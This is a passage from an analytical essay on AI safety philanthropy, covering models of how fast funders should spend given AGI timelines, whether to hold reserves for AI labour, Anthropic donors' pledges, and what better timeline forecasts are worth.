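The best pace also depends on diminishing returns, because a funder that spends everything in one year gets poor value for the last dollars. The simplest version of the problem has an exact answer. Suppose that spending *x* in a year adds x^η to a stock of research, and that what counts is how much research exists when transformative AI arrives. Let *r* be the return on investments and *h* the yearly chance of arrival, which is ln 2 divided by the median in years. The best plan is to spend the same share of the remaining capital every year:

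s = (h − ηr) / (1 − η)

The table sets η at 0.3, Cook's guess for research. A zero means the funder should keep saving as long as it can earn that return.

| Yearly return | Median 20 years | Median 12 years | Median 8 years | Median 4 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 23% | 47% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 16% | 41% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 28% |

At a 5% return, the fund should shrink from the start if the median timeline estimate is less than about fourteen years away. Each percentage point added to the discount rate, for example to account for the risk of nuclear war, raises the pace of spending by about 1.4 percentage points.

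A funder that spends at the wrong pace loses a fair amount of value. At a 5% return, a funder that keeps spending 6% a year after its median timeline estimate falls from twelve years to four loses 14% of the value it could have achieved. One that spends 23% a year when the true median is twelve years loses 18%. With the same diminishing returns, a funder that kept splitting its money evenly between two kinds of work after one of them lost half its weight would lose only 2%.

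### Dickens's model

In Dickens's 2021 model, all AI safety donors act as one and decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Both quantities follow a long-tailed log-normal distribution, so AGI could easily come many decades after the median date. If the donors have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can spend their remaining capital on other good things. The value of that capital grows with the logarithm of the amount. If they haven't paid for enough research, everyone dies and the remaining capital is worth nothing.

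If the median estimate for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year. Donors should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and should slow down again if the median date passes without it, because the long tail then makes a much later date more likely. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards.

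Dickens didn't trust the model for exact rates. It assumes, for instance, that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The model that Cook and Corlouer built for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022 also has a single funder in charge of all the money. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In a simplified form, the funder's capital *M* grows at the rate *r* and falls by whatever it spends, *x*:

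dM/dt = r × M − x

Spending adds to a stock of research, *R*, with diminishing returns:

dR/dt = x^η

A steady programme therefore produces more than a last-minute rush with the same money.

If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance that it goes well depends on how much research exists by then. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R(t) − R₀)))

Here R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. A little more research helps most in the middle of the curve. It hardly helps near the bottom, where the problem is still far from solved, or at the top, where success is already likely.

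The funder's goal, *U*, is the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, each weighted by its probability:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) dt

This is the expected value formula again, with a continuous range of dates instead of a list. Money the funder still holds when AGI arrives adds nothing to U.

The full version adds a second stock, influence over AI development, which covers everything from personal connections to laws. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence fades much faster and gets more expensive over time. The two combine into a measure of preparedness, in which each can partly replace the other. A further discount of 2% a year accounts for other catastrophes. The main results leave out an optional warning period before AGI. The equations have no closed-form solution, so Cook and Corlouer searched for the best schedule numerically, using methods that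 can miss it.

The model covers three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had come in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Added preparedness also raises the chance of success more slowly when the problem is harder. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

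The table gives the best average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year. The figures in brackets are the gain in the chance of success compared with a funder that always spends 2% on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
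| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. They are also lower bounds within the model, because a better schedule might exist. Cook and Corlouer's write-up is not always consistent. It also gives rates of 6.5% and 9% for the hard case with a 2050 median, and elsewhere puts the gain in the middle cell at around 30%.

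Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year in 2022, so every rate in the table would be an increase. With the $4 billion in capital they assumed, spending in the medium case with a 2030 median would rise from about $120 million a year to $1.2 billion. Some readers doubted that the field could use that much. One suspected that a sudden increase in spending would do harm, for instance by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste. The model leaves out such harms.

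The AGI date affects the best rate of spending most when the problem is hard. If AGI is probably decades away, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is eight years away, it has no time to save.

The pace varies sevenfold across the table, but the split between research and influence stays close to half and half in every cell. Timelines may still matter for the mix in ways the model can't capture, because it assumes that a dollar becomes research or influence as soon as the funder spends it. A five-year theory programme and a four-month experiment both count as research with no payoff delay, so the arrival discount applies equally to both. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* describes a related model, for causes such as global health, that separates fast from slow work. In that model, a high enough chance of early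 AGI can make the fast work the better buy.

### Why the two models disagree

Dickens's best spending rate for a ten-year median is 5% a year, while Cook and Corlouer's for an eight-year median is 25–35%. The two-year difference in medians can't explain this gap. The most important reason is probably that Dickens's donors can enjoy unspent money after AGI, so they always have a reason to keep some back. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent much more of the budget each decade, in some cases all of it. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, so more aggressive donating makes sense.

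The best pace also depends on how wasteful it is to spend quickly. In Dickens's model, donors can buy any amount of research at once, so they lose little by letting their money grow until AGI looks close. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder that waited and then rushed would get much less for its money, which favours starting early.

A foundation that exists only to make AI safe is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder. One that also plans to fight poverty or disease after a safe transition is closer to Dickens's donors, if it believes its money will still have value then.

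Cook and Corlouer's second model gives results closer to Dickens's. It covers the movement's whole capacity, including skills, people and trust, which they expected to grow by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Direct work uses up this capacity and soon goes out of date. In the model, the movement should use 5–10% of its capacity each year on direct work if the median AGI date is 2030, and up to about 3% if it is later. Use peaks only after AGI's most likely arrival year, which one reader thought might be a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer replied that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity is growing faster than the chance of being in time is falling.

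### Which inputs drive the pace?

A funder with a larger endowment should spend a larger share of its capital, because it can aim directly for the steep middle of the S-curve. Increasing the endowment from the assumed $4 billion to $40 billion raises the discounted chance of success from 32% to 67%, while reducing it to $400 million lowers the chance to 9%.

The growth rate of capital also matters, but models differ on whether lower growth means spending faster or slower. In the simple formula, lower growth raises the best spending rate because waiting earns less. Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 20% a year, falling towards 8.5%. When they lowered it, the best spending rate fell too, though it stayed above what funders were actually spending. The S-curve may explain the difference, since a funder that expects to become rich can afford to spend now. Dickens adapted the 2021 model to people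 instead of money and found, as in the simple formula, that high returns favour waiting. If recruitment brings a return of 20% a year, the field has 1% of the workers it needs and the median timeline is 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050 and only then begin research.

A higher discount rate speeds up spending in all these models. Cook and Corlouer discount by 2% a year for catastrophes other than AI, which looks high next to the figures in Ord's *The Precipice*, which imply less than 0.1%. Using 0.1% would lower the annual spending rate in the simple formula by almost three percentage points.

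Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder should spend faster if returns on spending diminish more slowly. In the simple formula, this holds only when the yearly chance of arrival is higher than the return on investments. Otherwise, slower-diminishing returns are a reason to save and spend a large sum later.

The split between research and influence depends most on whether research can replace influence. If AI companies will adopt good safety methods without outside pressure, almost all the money should go to research. If research is useless without influence, the funder should spend quickly to buy influence, which was the scarcer of the two in 2022.

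### When should a funder bet on one timeline?

A funder can also bet on a particular arrival date through how fast it spends. One that expects AGI soon might still save because it thinks it can't do much about an early arrival and should prepare for a late one. Cook and Corlouer found this worthwhile only occasionally. In their example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AGI came immediately is only 0.1%. The funder starts far out on the flat part of the curve, and a few decades of saving and research could bring it to the steep part. The bet also requires a low discount rate, 0.5% in the example, and influence that either stays affordable or doesn't matter much.

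The opposite bet is to spend fast while expecting AGI to be far away. It makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or will soon cost much more. A funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 might buy influence at once, before governments and large companies start competing for it. Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to study this bet because the opportunity to make it would pass. Governments and large companies have since become far more involved in AI, so for a funder starting in December 2026, much of that opportunity has probably gone.

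### How far to trust the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, many of them Cook's quick guesses. When Cook later varied nearly all of them at once, the model's best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year.

The paper describes the treatment of outside research as the model's biggest weakness. Academics, companies and governments also study AI safety, but the model doesn't represent their work separately. If they will do a lot of it, the funder's own spending schedule matters little. This affects long timelines most, because outsiders then have more time to contribute. The model also fixes the date when AGI arrives, so it can't show the benefit of a campaign to delay AGI. It can account for AI speeding up safety research only through a change to the inputs.

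Trammell thought the model was roughly the right approach for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game that quickly becomes too hard to solve. Trammell also found errors that he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One made the value of money in the warning period depend on whether the user counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results excluded the warning period, and that treating AI safety funders as a single funder is a fair approximation because their goals are similar enough.

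As a partial check, the simple formula with a discount of 2% and a return of 8.5% gives a spending rate of about 5% a year for a median eighteen years away and 12% for one eight years away. Cook and Corlouer's medium case gives 12% and 30%. The levels are far apart, but both rise by a factor of about 2.5. The models are therefore better evidence about how much to speed up spending when timelines shorten than about what the rate should be.

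### What has changed since 2022

Several of the inputs were out of date within weeks. Cook estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, and assumed that roughly 15% of it, or at least $4 billion, was meant for AI safety. But $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. Without his fortune, 15% comes to $2.3 billion. The estimate of 20% growth also included his fortune, and without it, growth since 2015 was about 6% a year.

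Stan reported in September 2026 that AI safety might receive $40 billion a year, depending on two AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. One such year would bring in ten times the $4 billion in Cook and Corlouer's model. If Cook and Corlouer are right that richer funders should spend a larger share, the money should be spent much faster than their model recommended for $4 billion. Their model also assumes that capital grows smoothly in proportion to what funders already hold, while this money would arrive in a few large lumps from new donors.

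The arrival dates need updating too. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022 and is now about four years away, which is sooner than any case in their table. Ord's median of 2038 is twelve years away, between the eight and eighteen years of their 2030 and 2040 cases.

Dickens returned to the question in May 2026 with a simpler method in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. It is for a donor who wants to give equal amounts each year until the singularity, after which the money no longer matters. Equal amounts are a compromise between giving early, when gifts can compound, and giving late, when better information is available. If the singularity is five years away, the donor should give 20% of the starting sum each year, and if it is ten years away, 10%. A donor who thinks both equally likely splits the money evenly between the two plans, giving 15% a year for five years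 and then 5% a year for another five. With a median timeline of seven years, the donor gives roughly 20% in the first year and less each year after.

In the log-normal version of Dickens's method, the first year's share is inversely proportional to the median if the relative spread of dates stays the same. A share of 20% at a median of seven years becomes about 12% at twelve years and 35% at four. Uncertainty also raises early giving. In the example with two dates, the average wait is seven and a half years, and a donor certain of that date would give 13% a year instead of 15%.

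AI companies face a similar question about computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If the computing for safety is taken from customers' share, the best plan under the baseline assumptions is again to do much of the safety work early, because what researchers learn lowers the danger later. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this plan lowers it to 51%. Unlike a foundation's money, a company's computing can't earn interest, so the result supports early safety work more directly than it supports early grants.

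### Returns on AI shares

Dickens's 2026 method leaves out investment returns, and a reader objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a 5% return would hardly change the results and that a few excellent years don't predict more of them. Other investors can see the same record, and stocks that have soared for three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards. The assumed return matters a great deal, because with a four-year median the simple formula gives a spending rate of 23% a year at a 5% return and 3% at a 50% return.

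High returns are also worth less if every funder earns them. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that philanthropists could multiply their money by 10 to 100. Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will multiply too, and a billion dollars that could be half of this year's funding would later be a tiny share of the total. With diminishing returns at η = 0.3, if one funder's money and the whole field's spending both grow tenfold, the funder does only twice as much good by waiting. If new donors make the field's spending grow a hundredfold while the funder's money still grows tenfold, the funder does 60% less good by waiting. Both figures leave out the chance that AGI comes before the funder spends the money.

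AI shares could also crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that many safety funders are heavily exposed. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. In the simple formula, a 10% risk of such a loss raises the best pace of spending by about three percentage points. The formula probably understates the problem, because it treats investment returns and arrival dates as independent. A crash would probably come with slower AI progress, so funders would be short of money on the longer timelines, where they would have the most time to use it. Funders could remove much of this risk by selling some of their shares, without rushing any grants.

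## Should funders hold money back for the last years before transformative AI?

The last year or two before transformative AI could be an unusually good time to spend money on safety. By then, AI systems might do much of a safety researcher's work, and funders would understand the danger better. Some people therefore think funders should hold some money in reserve until AI reaches that stage.

### Buying research from AI systems

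A funder that wants ten times as much safety research today needs roughly ten times as many good researchers. Forethought points out that this limit disappears for any job AI can do, because an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. In Forethought's podcast, MacAskill and a colleague, Tom Davidson, discuss the case for giving most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems would speed up AI research itself. Intellectual work would become cheap, and donors could find bargains if they adapted faster than large institutions. They could use AI systems to research interpretability, computer security, or neglected subjects such as population ethics.

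In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%. Ignoring investment returns, the first estimate means giving away about 1.5% of the money each year, and the second means giving away 10–18%.

AI can't fully replace human workers yet, but Carol N points out that it can already do many of their tasks. In safety research, it should be most useful on problems that people have already identified and know how to measure, because they can easily tell whether a fix works.

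Money could therefore buy many attempts at well-defined problems, but someone would still have to choose the problems and decide whether the answers mattered. A funder with a large reserve and no experienced staff could spend the money quickly and learn little. Carol N has a deeper worry, because waiting until AI is more capable and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over.

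If AI can already do useful safety work, funders can start paying for it now. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, urges funders to reward projects that can usefully spend $100 million or more on AI labour, and calls for the field to spend $1–50 billion a year over the next two to three years. Early projects would show which tasks AI can do and produce tools that later funders could use. The remaining reason to wait is that a dollar should buy more or better AI labour in a few years.

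### What a warning would be worth

Cook and Corlouer's spending model has an optional warning period, in which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and spends part of its remaining money in a rush. The model measures utility as the discounted chance that AGI goes well. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, spending 10% of the money with six months' warning raises utility by 36%, and spending 20% with a year's warning raises it by 56%. A 36% gain would lift a 30% chance to about 41%.

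Cook based the six months on a guess about how far a reckless company would lag behind a careful one that had built AGI but was holding it back. The plausible range ran from one month to two years. The 10% allowed for doubts about whether the warning was real, assets that are hard to sell, and the time it takes to make grants.

Cook expected that doubling research spending during the warning period would produce only 3.5% more research, compared with 23% more in normal times. The most useful work might happen inside secure AI companies that outsiders could not enter, and people who expected AGI within months might not care much about pay. But the problem would be clearer, and more people would be willing to listen. Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects very capable AI assistants should assume much higher returns in this period.

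A warning period also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer found surprising. This is probably because, with their inputs, doubling the stock of research at the time of the warning makes last-minute research 23% more productive. When Cook later ran a version in which late spending had the same returns as early spending, he expected the option of a final rush to lower earlier spending. The case for a reserve thus depends on how effective late spending is, which nobody has measured.

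The 36% and 56% are also unreliable because they come from the part of the model where Trammell found the units error. A funder with $4 billion that spends 10% of it in six months spends at a rate of $800 million a year. In the model, this money produces research 19% as fast as it would in normal times if the user counts in millions, but 0.6% as fast if the user counts in dollars. Both figures are before allowing for the help of earlier research. Cook counted in millions, but had no particular reason to.

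The model also leaves out false alarms. A real funder will see a series of ambiguous signs, and could spend its reserves years too early or still be waiting for confirmation when transformative AI arrives.

### Organisations need time to grow

Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. It expects many new donors, and wants to fund a larger field now so that organisations can use the new money well when it arrives.

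*We need unhobbled donors* notes that an organisation may need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and that a late donor will struggle to find a substitute for that trust. It argues that existing donors would lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. Funders also improve with practice. Carol N doubts that a donor can move quickly from small grants to huge ones, and points out that early grants leave time to see what worked.

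MacAskill shares part of this concern. He worries that the argument for waiting would fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that must be learned one after another, because AI labour could not speed those up. He also thinks the best use of money now is often to help donors give more, and give it better, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants to young organisations already do this. If she is right, much of the spending MacAskill would allow before 2029 is spending his critics also want, and they disagree mainly about the amount.

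Some opportunities also have fixed dates. Money held back until after an election, for example, can't influence that election. Carol N expected people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American election, and likely more in 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, opposes holding any money back. He argues that by the time it is spent, either humanity will have lost, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N attributes his disagreement with MacAskill to their different goals for the money. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so a donor could still do a great deal of good late on by influencing which of them happens. A funder that mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has less use for a reserve.

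A reserve is hardest to use if timelines are very short. Forethought expects faster progress in that case, which would leave little time between AI that can do a researcher's job and superintelligence.

### When does waiting pay?

Three quantities decide whether a dollar does more good now or later: how much it grows, how much more each dollar buys at the later date, and the chance that the funder can still spend it in time. Waiting pays if

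growth × extra purchasing power × chance of spending it in time > 1

Suppose money grows by 10% a year for two years, which multiplies it by 1.21. Suppose also that each dollar will then buy twice as much safety work as it does today, and that there is a 40% chance of spending it in time. Waiting would then produce 1.21 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.97 times as much safety work, on average, as giving now, so giving now is slightly better. At a 42% chance, waiting would be better. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points, but a funder this close to the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

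The table shows how high the chance of spending the money in time must be for waiting to pay.

| Value of investments after two years | Same purchasing power | Twice the purchasing power | Five times the purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.21 (10% a year) | 83% | 41% | 17% |
| × 2.25 (50% a year) | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| × 0.2 (a crash of 80%) | never pays | never pays | 100% |

The effect of timelines depends on what the funder is waiting for. If it plans to spend on a fixed date two years away, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived is 89% with a median of twelve years and 71% with a median of four. Suppose the chance that AI labour will be good enough by then is three in four, and so is the chance that the funder can distribute the money. The chance that all three conditions hold is then 50% with the longer median and 40% with the shorter. Multiplying by the growth and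 purchasing power from the first example gives 1.21 and 0.96. The product is above 1, and the funder should wait, if its median is more than about four and a half years away.

If the funder instead plans to spend when AI can do safety research, the arrival date of transformative AI matters much less, because shorter timelines bring that moment forward too. The gap between AI that can do safety research and AI that is dangerous matters more, so the funder should respond to news about the size of that gap, even if its median date stays the same.

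The product also doesn't account for diminishing returns. With η = 0.3, a funder that supplied all the field's money in both periods should hold back about 28% of its money even when the product is 0.97, because the first dollars of late spending would go to the best late projects. But if other donors will give later anyway, they will fund those projects. Once their money is worth more than about 40% of what the funder has now, the funder should hold back nothing.

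### Donors who own AI companies

Other donors will probably bring a lot of money later. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had set up a charitable fund with 5% of its stock, and employees had pledged shares that the company would match. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued these commitments at about $144 billion, using the closing price on 23 November. Much of this will go to other causes, but if 5% went to AI safety, that would be about $7 billion, more than the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed all AI safety funders had in 2022.

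The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Most employees cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year. These donors must hold a reserve for now, which gives donors with cash a good reason to spend theirs first. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made this argument a year before the listing. Its author normally gave 50% and was considering using savings to give more. The post mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market's median listing date of June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation.

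The later money may not arrive in time. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and employees can leave shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Money may also not be the main shortage by then. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expects that anything with a clear case will find funding, and that important projects that are hard to reason about will lack attention.

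The size of the pledges changes with the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price in October to value the founders' pledge. The offer price a few weeks later made it worth 40% more. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported their drop below the offer price five days after the debut. They then rose 34% in a week, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*. The commitments that Canelakes describes lost $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

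Anthropic's giving could also rise faster than its share price. Its board may add another 2% of the company to the charitable fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. If the board did so after the first such rise, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to nearly $150 billion.

### Will the money arrive when it is needed?

AI shares tend to rise when transformative AI looks closer, because investors expect large profits sooner, and would probably fall if AI progress stalled. A funder that owns them therefore can't just use average figures in the break-even formula. In this invented example, early and late arrival are equally likely.

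| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI shares | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.75 |
| Extra purchasing power | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Chance of spending in time | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average of the two products is 0.9, so the funder should give now. Multiplying the three averages instead gives 1.4, which wrongly favors waiting because it ignores that the funder's shares grow most in the case where it has the least time to spend the proceeds.

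The result changes if money is more useful on short timelines. If a dollar buys three times as much as today when transformative AI arrives early, and the same as today when it arrives late, the average purchasing power is still 2, but the products become 1.8 and 0.3. Their average is 1.05, so waiting is better than spending now.

Mission hedging is an investment strategy for situations like this, in which a funder buys assets that will be worth most if the problem it works on gets worse. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* illustrates it with a climate funder that buys oil shares, because heavy use of oil would raise both their price and the damage to the climate. In its example, an ordinary investor holds 10% in an oil company and the mission hedger holds 19%. Anyone with a broad share portfolio already owns some AI companies, so an AI safety funder using this strategy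 would hold more in them than an ordinary investor does.

Whether AI safety funders should hold money back depends on the timeline in which an extra dollar does the most good. A funder who thinks early arrival is more dangerous and more neglected has a reason to buy AI shares. But if people with AI safety experience will be scarcer than money on short timelines, as Forethought expects, the field instead needs investments that keep their value if AI progress slows and there are years left to use the money.

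Shares in a single company are also a crude hedge. On 23 November, the Nasdaq rose by about 6% while Anthropic fell by 1.4%. A rival could overtake Anthropic as transformative AI got closer, and donors who hold its shares would then lose money in the scenario they were hedging against. A founder with nearly all their wealth in one company holds far more of its stock than any hedge would require. Once the restrictions end, they could sell part of the stake and still be richer if AI comes soon.

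Donors who can't sell yet can use the delay to hire grantmakers and choose projects, so that preparation takes up less of the remaining time. Organisations should be more careful about hiring before the pledged money arrives. When FTX's money disappeared in 2022, people who had left other jobs to start AI safety projects had to compete for much scarcer funding. A funder with cash could prevent a repeat by guaranteeing a year or two of salaries at organisations that expand before the new donors can pay. This would require a far smaller reserve than buying research from AI systems.

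## What is a better timeline estimate worth to a funder?

A funder that doubts its timeline estimate can pay for a better one by hiring forecasters, supporting research on AI trends, or offering prizes for arguments that change its mind. The money comes out of its other grants, so the funder needs some idea of what a better estimate would be worth.

The value of a better timeline estimate to a funder is the expected gain from choosing grants after learning the estimate instead of before. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is zero if the funder would make the same grants whatever the estimate turned out to be.

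### Three plans

Suppose a foundation can choose among three plans. The numbers are again invented.

| Plan | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 |
| Balanced | 8 | 7 |
| Slow build | 3 | 8 |

If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the sprint has an expected value of 4 + 6p, the balanced plan 7 + p, and the slow build 8 − 5p. The balanced plan is a close second on both timelines, so it has the highest expected value over a wide range of forecasts, from *p* = 1/6 to *p* = 0.6.

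At *p* = 0.5 the balanced plan scores 7.5. If the foundation knew which timeline was true, it would choose the sprint half the time and score 10, and choose the slow build the other half and score 8, for an average of 9. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.5, or 20% of the balanced plan's score.

No forecaster can offer perfect knowledge, but a good study might move the probability part of the way towards 0% or 100%. The foundation can't know beforehand which way it will move. The table covers studies that are equally likely to raise or lower the 50% probability by a given amount.

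| Probability after the study | Best plan afterwards | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | balanced either way | 0 |
| 30% or 70% | balanced or sprint | 0.25 |
| 10% or 90% | slow build or sprint | 0.95 |
| 0% or 100% | slow build or sprint | 1.5 |

A study that moves the estimate by ten points is worth nothing to this foundation, and one that moves it by twenty is worth only a sixth as much as certainty. If the starting estimate were 60%, however, the sprint and the balanced plan would tie, and a study that moved the estimate ten points either way would be worth 0.25. Small improvements in a forecast are mainly useful to funders who are already undecided between two plans.

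Suppose the foundation has $100 million. If results are proportional to money, it could pay about $3 million for the study worth 0.25 and break even. If returns diminish at η = 0.3, it could pay about $10 million, because it would lose little by dropping the weakest grants in such a large budget.

Studies also take time. If the foundation stopped all its grants for a year to wait for a perfect answer, and its median timeline was four years, transformative AI would have a 16% chance of arriving during the wait. That would cut the expected value from 9 to about 7.6, barely better than choosing at once. With a twelve-year median, the expected value would fall only to 8.5. A funder can avoid most of this loss by continuing to make the grants it would make under any forecast.

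### What Cook's model adds

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the spending model from two months earlier to calculate the value of better forecasts. The funder is unsure which of two AGI forecasts to believe, one with a median of 2027 and one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder who gives each forecast 50% credence has an overall median of 2030 and a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives after 2041.

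For each credence *p* in the short forecast, the model finds the best spending schedule, S(p). If the funder's credence then changes to *q*, the gain from changing the schedule to match is

U(S(q) | q) − U(S(p) | q)

where U is the discounted chance that AGI goes well. Both terms use the new credence, so the formula measures how much better the new schedule is by the funder's updated beliefs.

*How important are accurate AI timelines* gives results for medium-difficulty problems, covering both a funder's money and the movement's wider capacity in people, skills and trust.

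| Model | Change of belief | Utility of old schedule | Utility of new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | from certain of 2039 to certain of 2027 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | from certain of 2027 to certain of 2039 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | from certain of 2039 to certain of 2027 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | from certain of 2027 to certain of 2039 | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

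Cook's summary reverses these results, giving a 40% gain for correcting a false certainty in medium timelines and 20% for correcting one in short timelines. The utilities support the figures in the table, and Cook writes in discussing them that people very confident in short timelines have more to gain. Cook probably swapped the two numbers in the summary. Anyone who read only the summary would think that spending too slowly is the worse mistake.

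In the model, spending too early is worse because the money would otherwise have grown. The loss is larger for capacity, which Cook expected to grow faster than money. False confidence in short timelines does the most harm when AI safety is hard, because if safety is easy, AGI will probably go well whatever the funder does.

The gains of 18–45% apply to people who are nearly certain and wrong. An undecided funder has much less to gain. By Cook's figures, a funder with 50% credence in each forecast would get an average utility of 0.175 by following the 2039 schedule. If it learned which forecast was right and followed the matching schedule, the average would rise by 10%, to 0.193. That 10% is an upper limit, because a schedule designed for an undecided funder should do better than the 2039 schedule, leaving less to gain. For capacity, the same calculation gives a limit of 6%.

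Cook also found that adjusting spending gains almost nothing when credence changes by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. When credence is near 50%, a ten-point change shifts the funder's median by about a year, so a funder whose median moves from 2030 to 2031 has little reason to make a new spending plan. In some cases in the money model, however, a slight rise in credence shifts the best schedule sharply towards early spending.

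Better estimates are worth more to people whose views new evidence could easily change. Cook gives the example of someone with 60% credence in the short forecast who expects further thought to have a one-quarter chance of leaving it there, a one-quarter chance of lowering it to 20%, and a one-half chance of raising it to 80%. The average is still 60%, as it must be, because anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. For the foundation with three plans, this much thinking would be worth 0.5, or about 7% of what the foundation could otherwise achieve.

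Cook was less confident in these results than in the original spending results, and expected the gains to shrink if the model used a more robust way of choosing between spending and saving. The comparison also assumes that a mistaken funder follows its schedule to the end. A real funder that was wrongly sure of AGI by 2027 would notice its mistake some years later and could save its remaining money, so the 35% is probably too high. And because funders in 2022 were spending too little even under the 2039 forecast, someone overconfident in short timelines would still have been right to ask them to spend more.

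These gains come almost entirely from adjusting the pace of spending, because the best split between research and influence hardly changes with timelines in Cook's model. A better forecast should therefore help a funder more in deciding how much to spend next year than in deciding how to divide it.

### The Future Fund's thresholds

Funders rarely say how far a forecast would have to move before they changed their grants. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the FTX fortune, did so in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of the fund's probabilities to a stated threshold.

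| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |

AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that would transform the world as much. The prize rose to $1.5 million if an entry moved the probability of AGI by 2043, or of catastrophe, below 3% or above 75%. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's. He led the announcement, and not everyone on the team necessarily shared his estimates.

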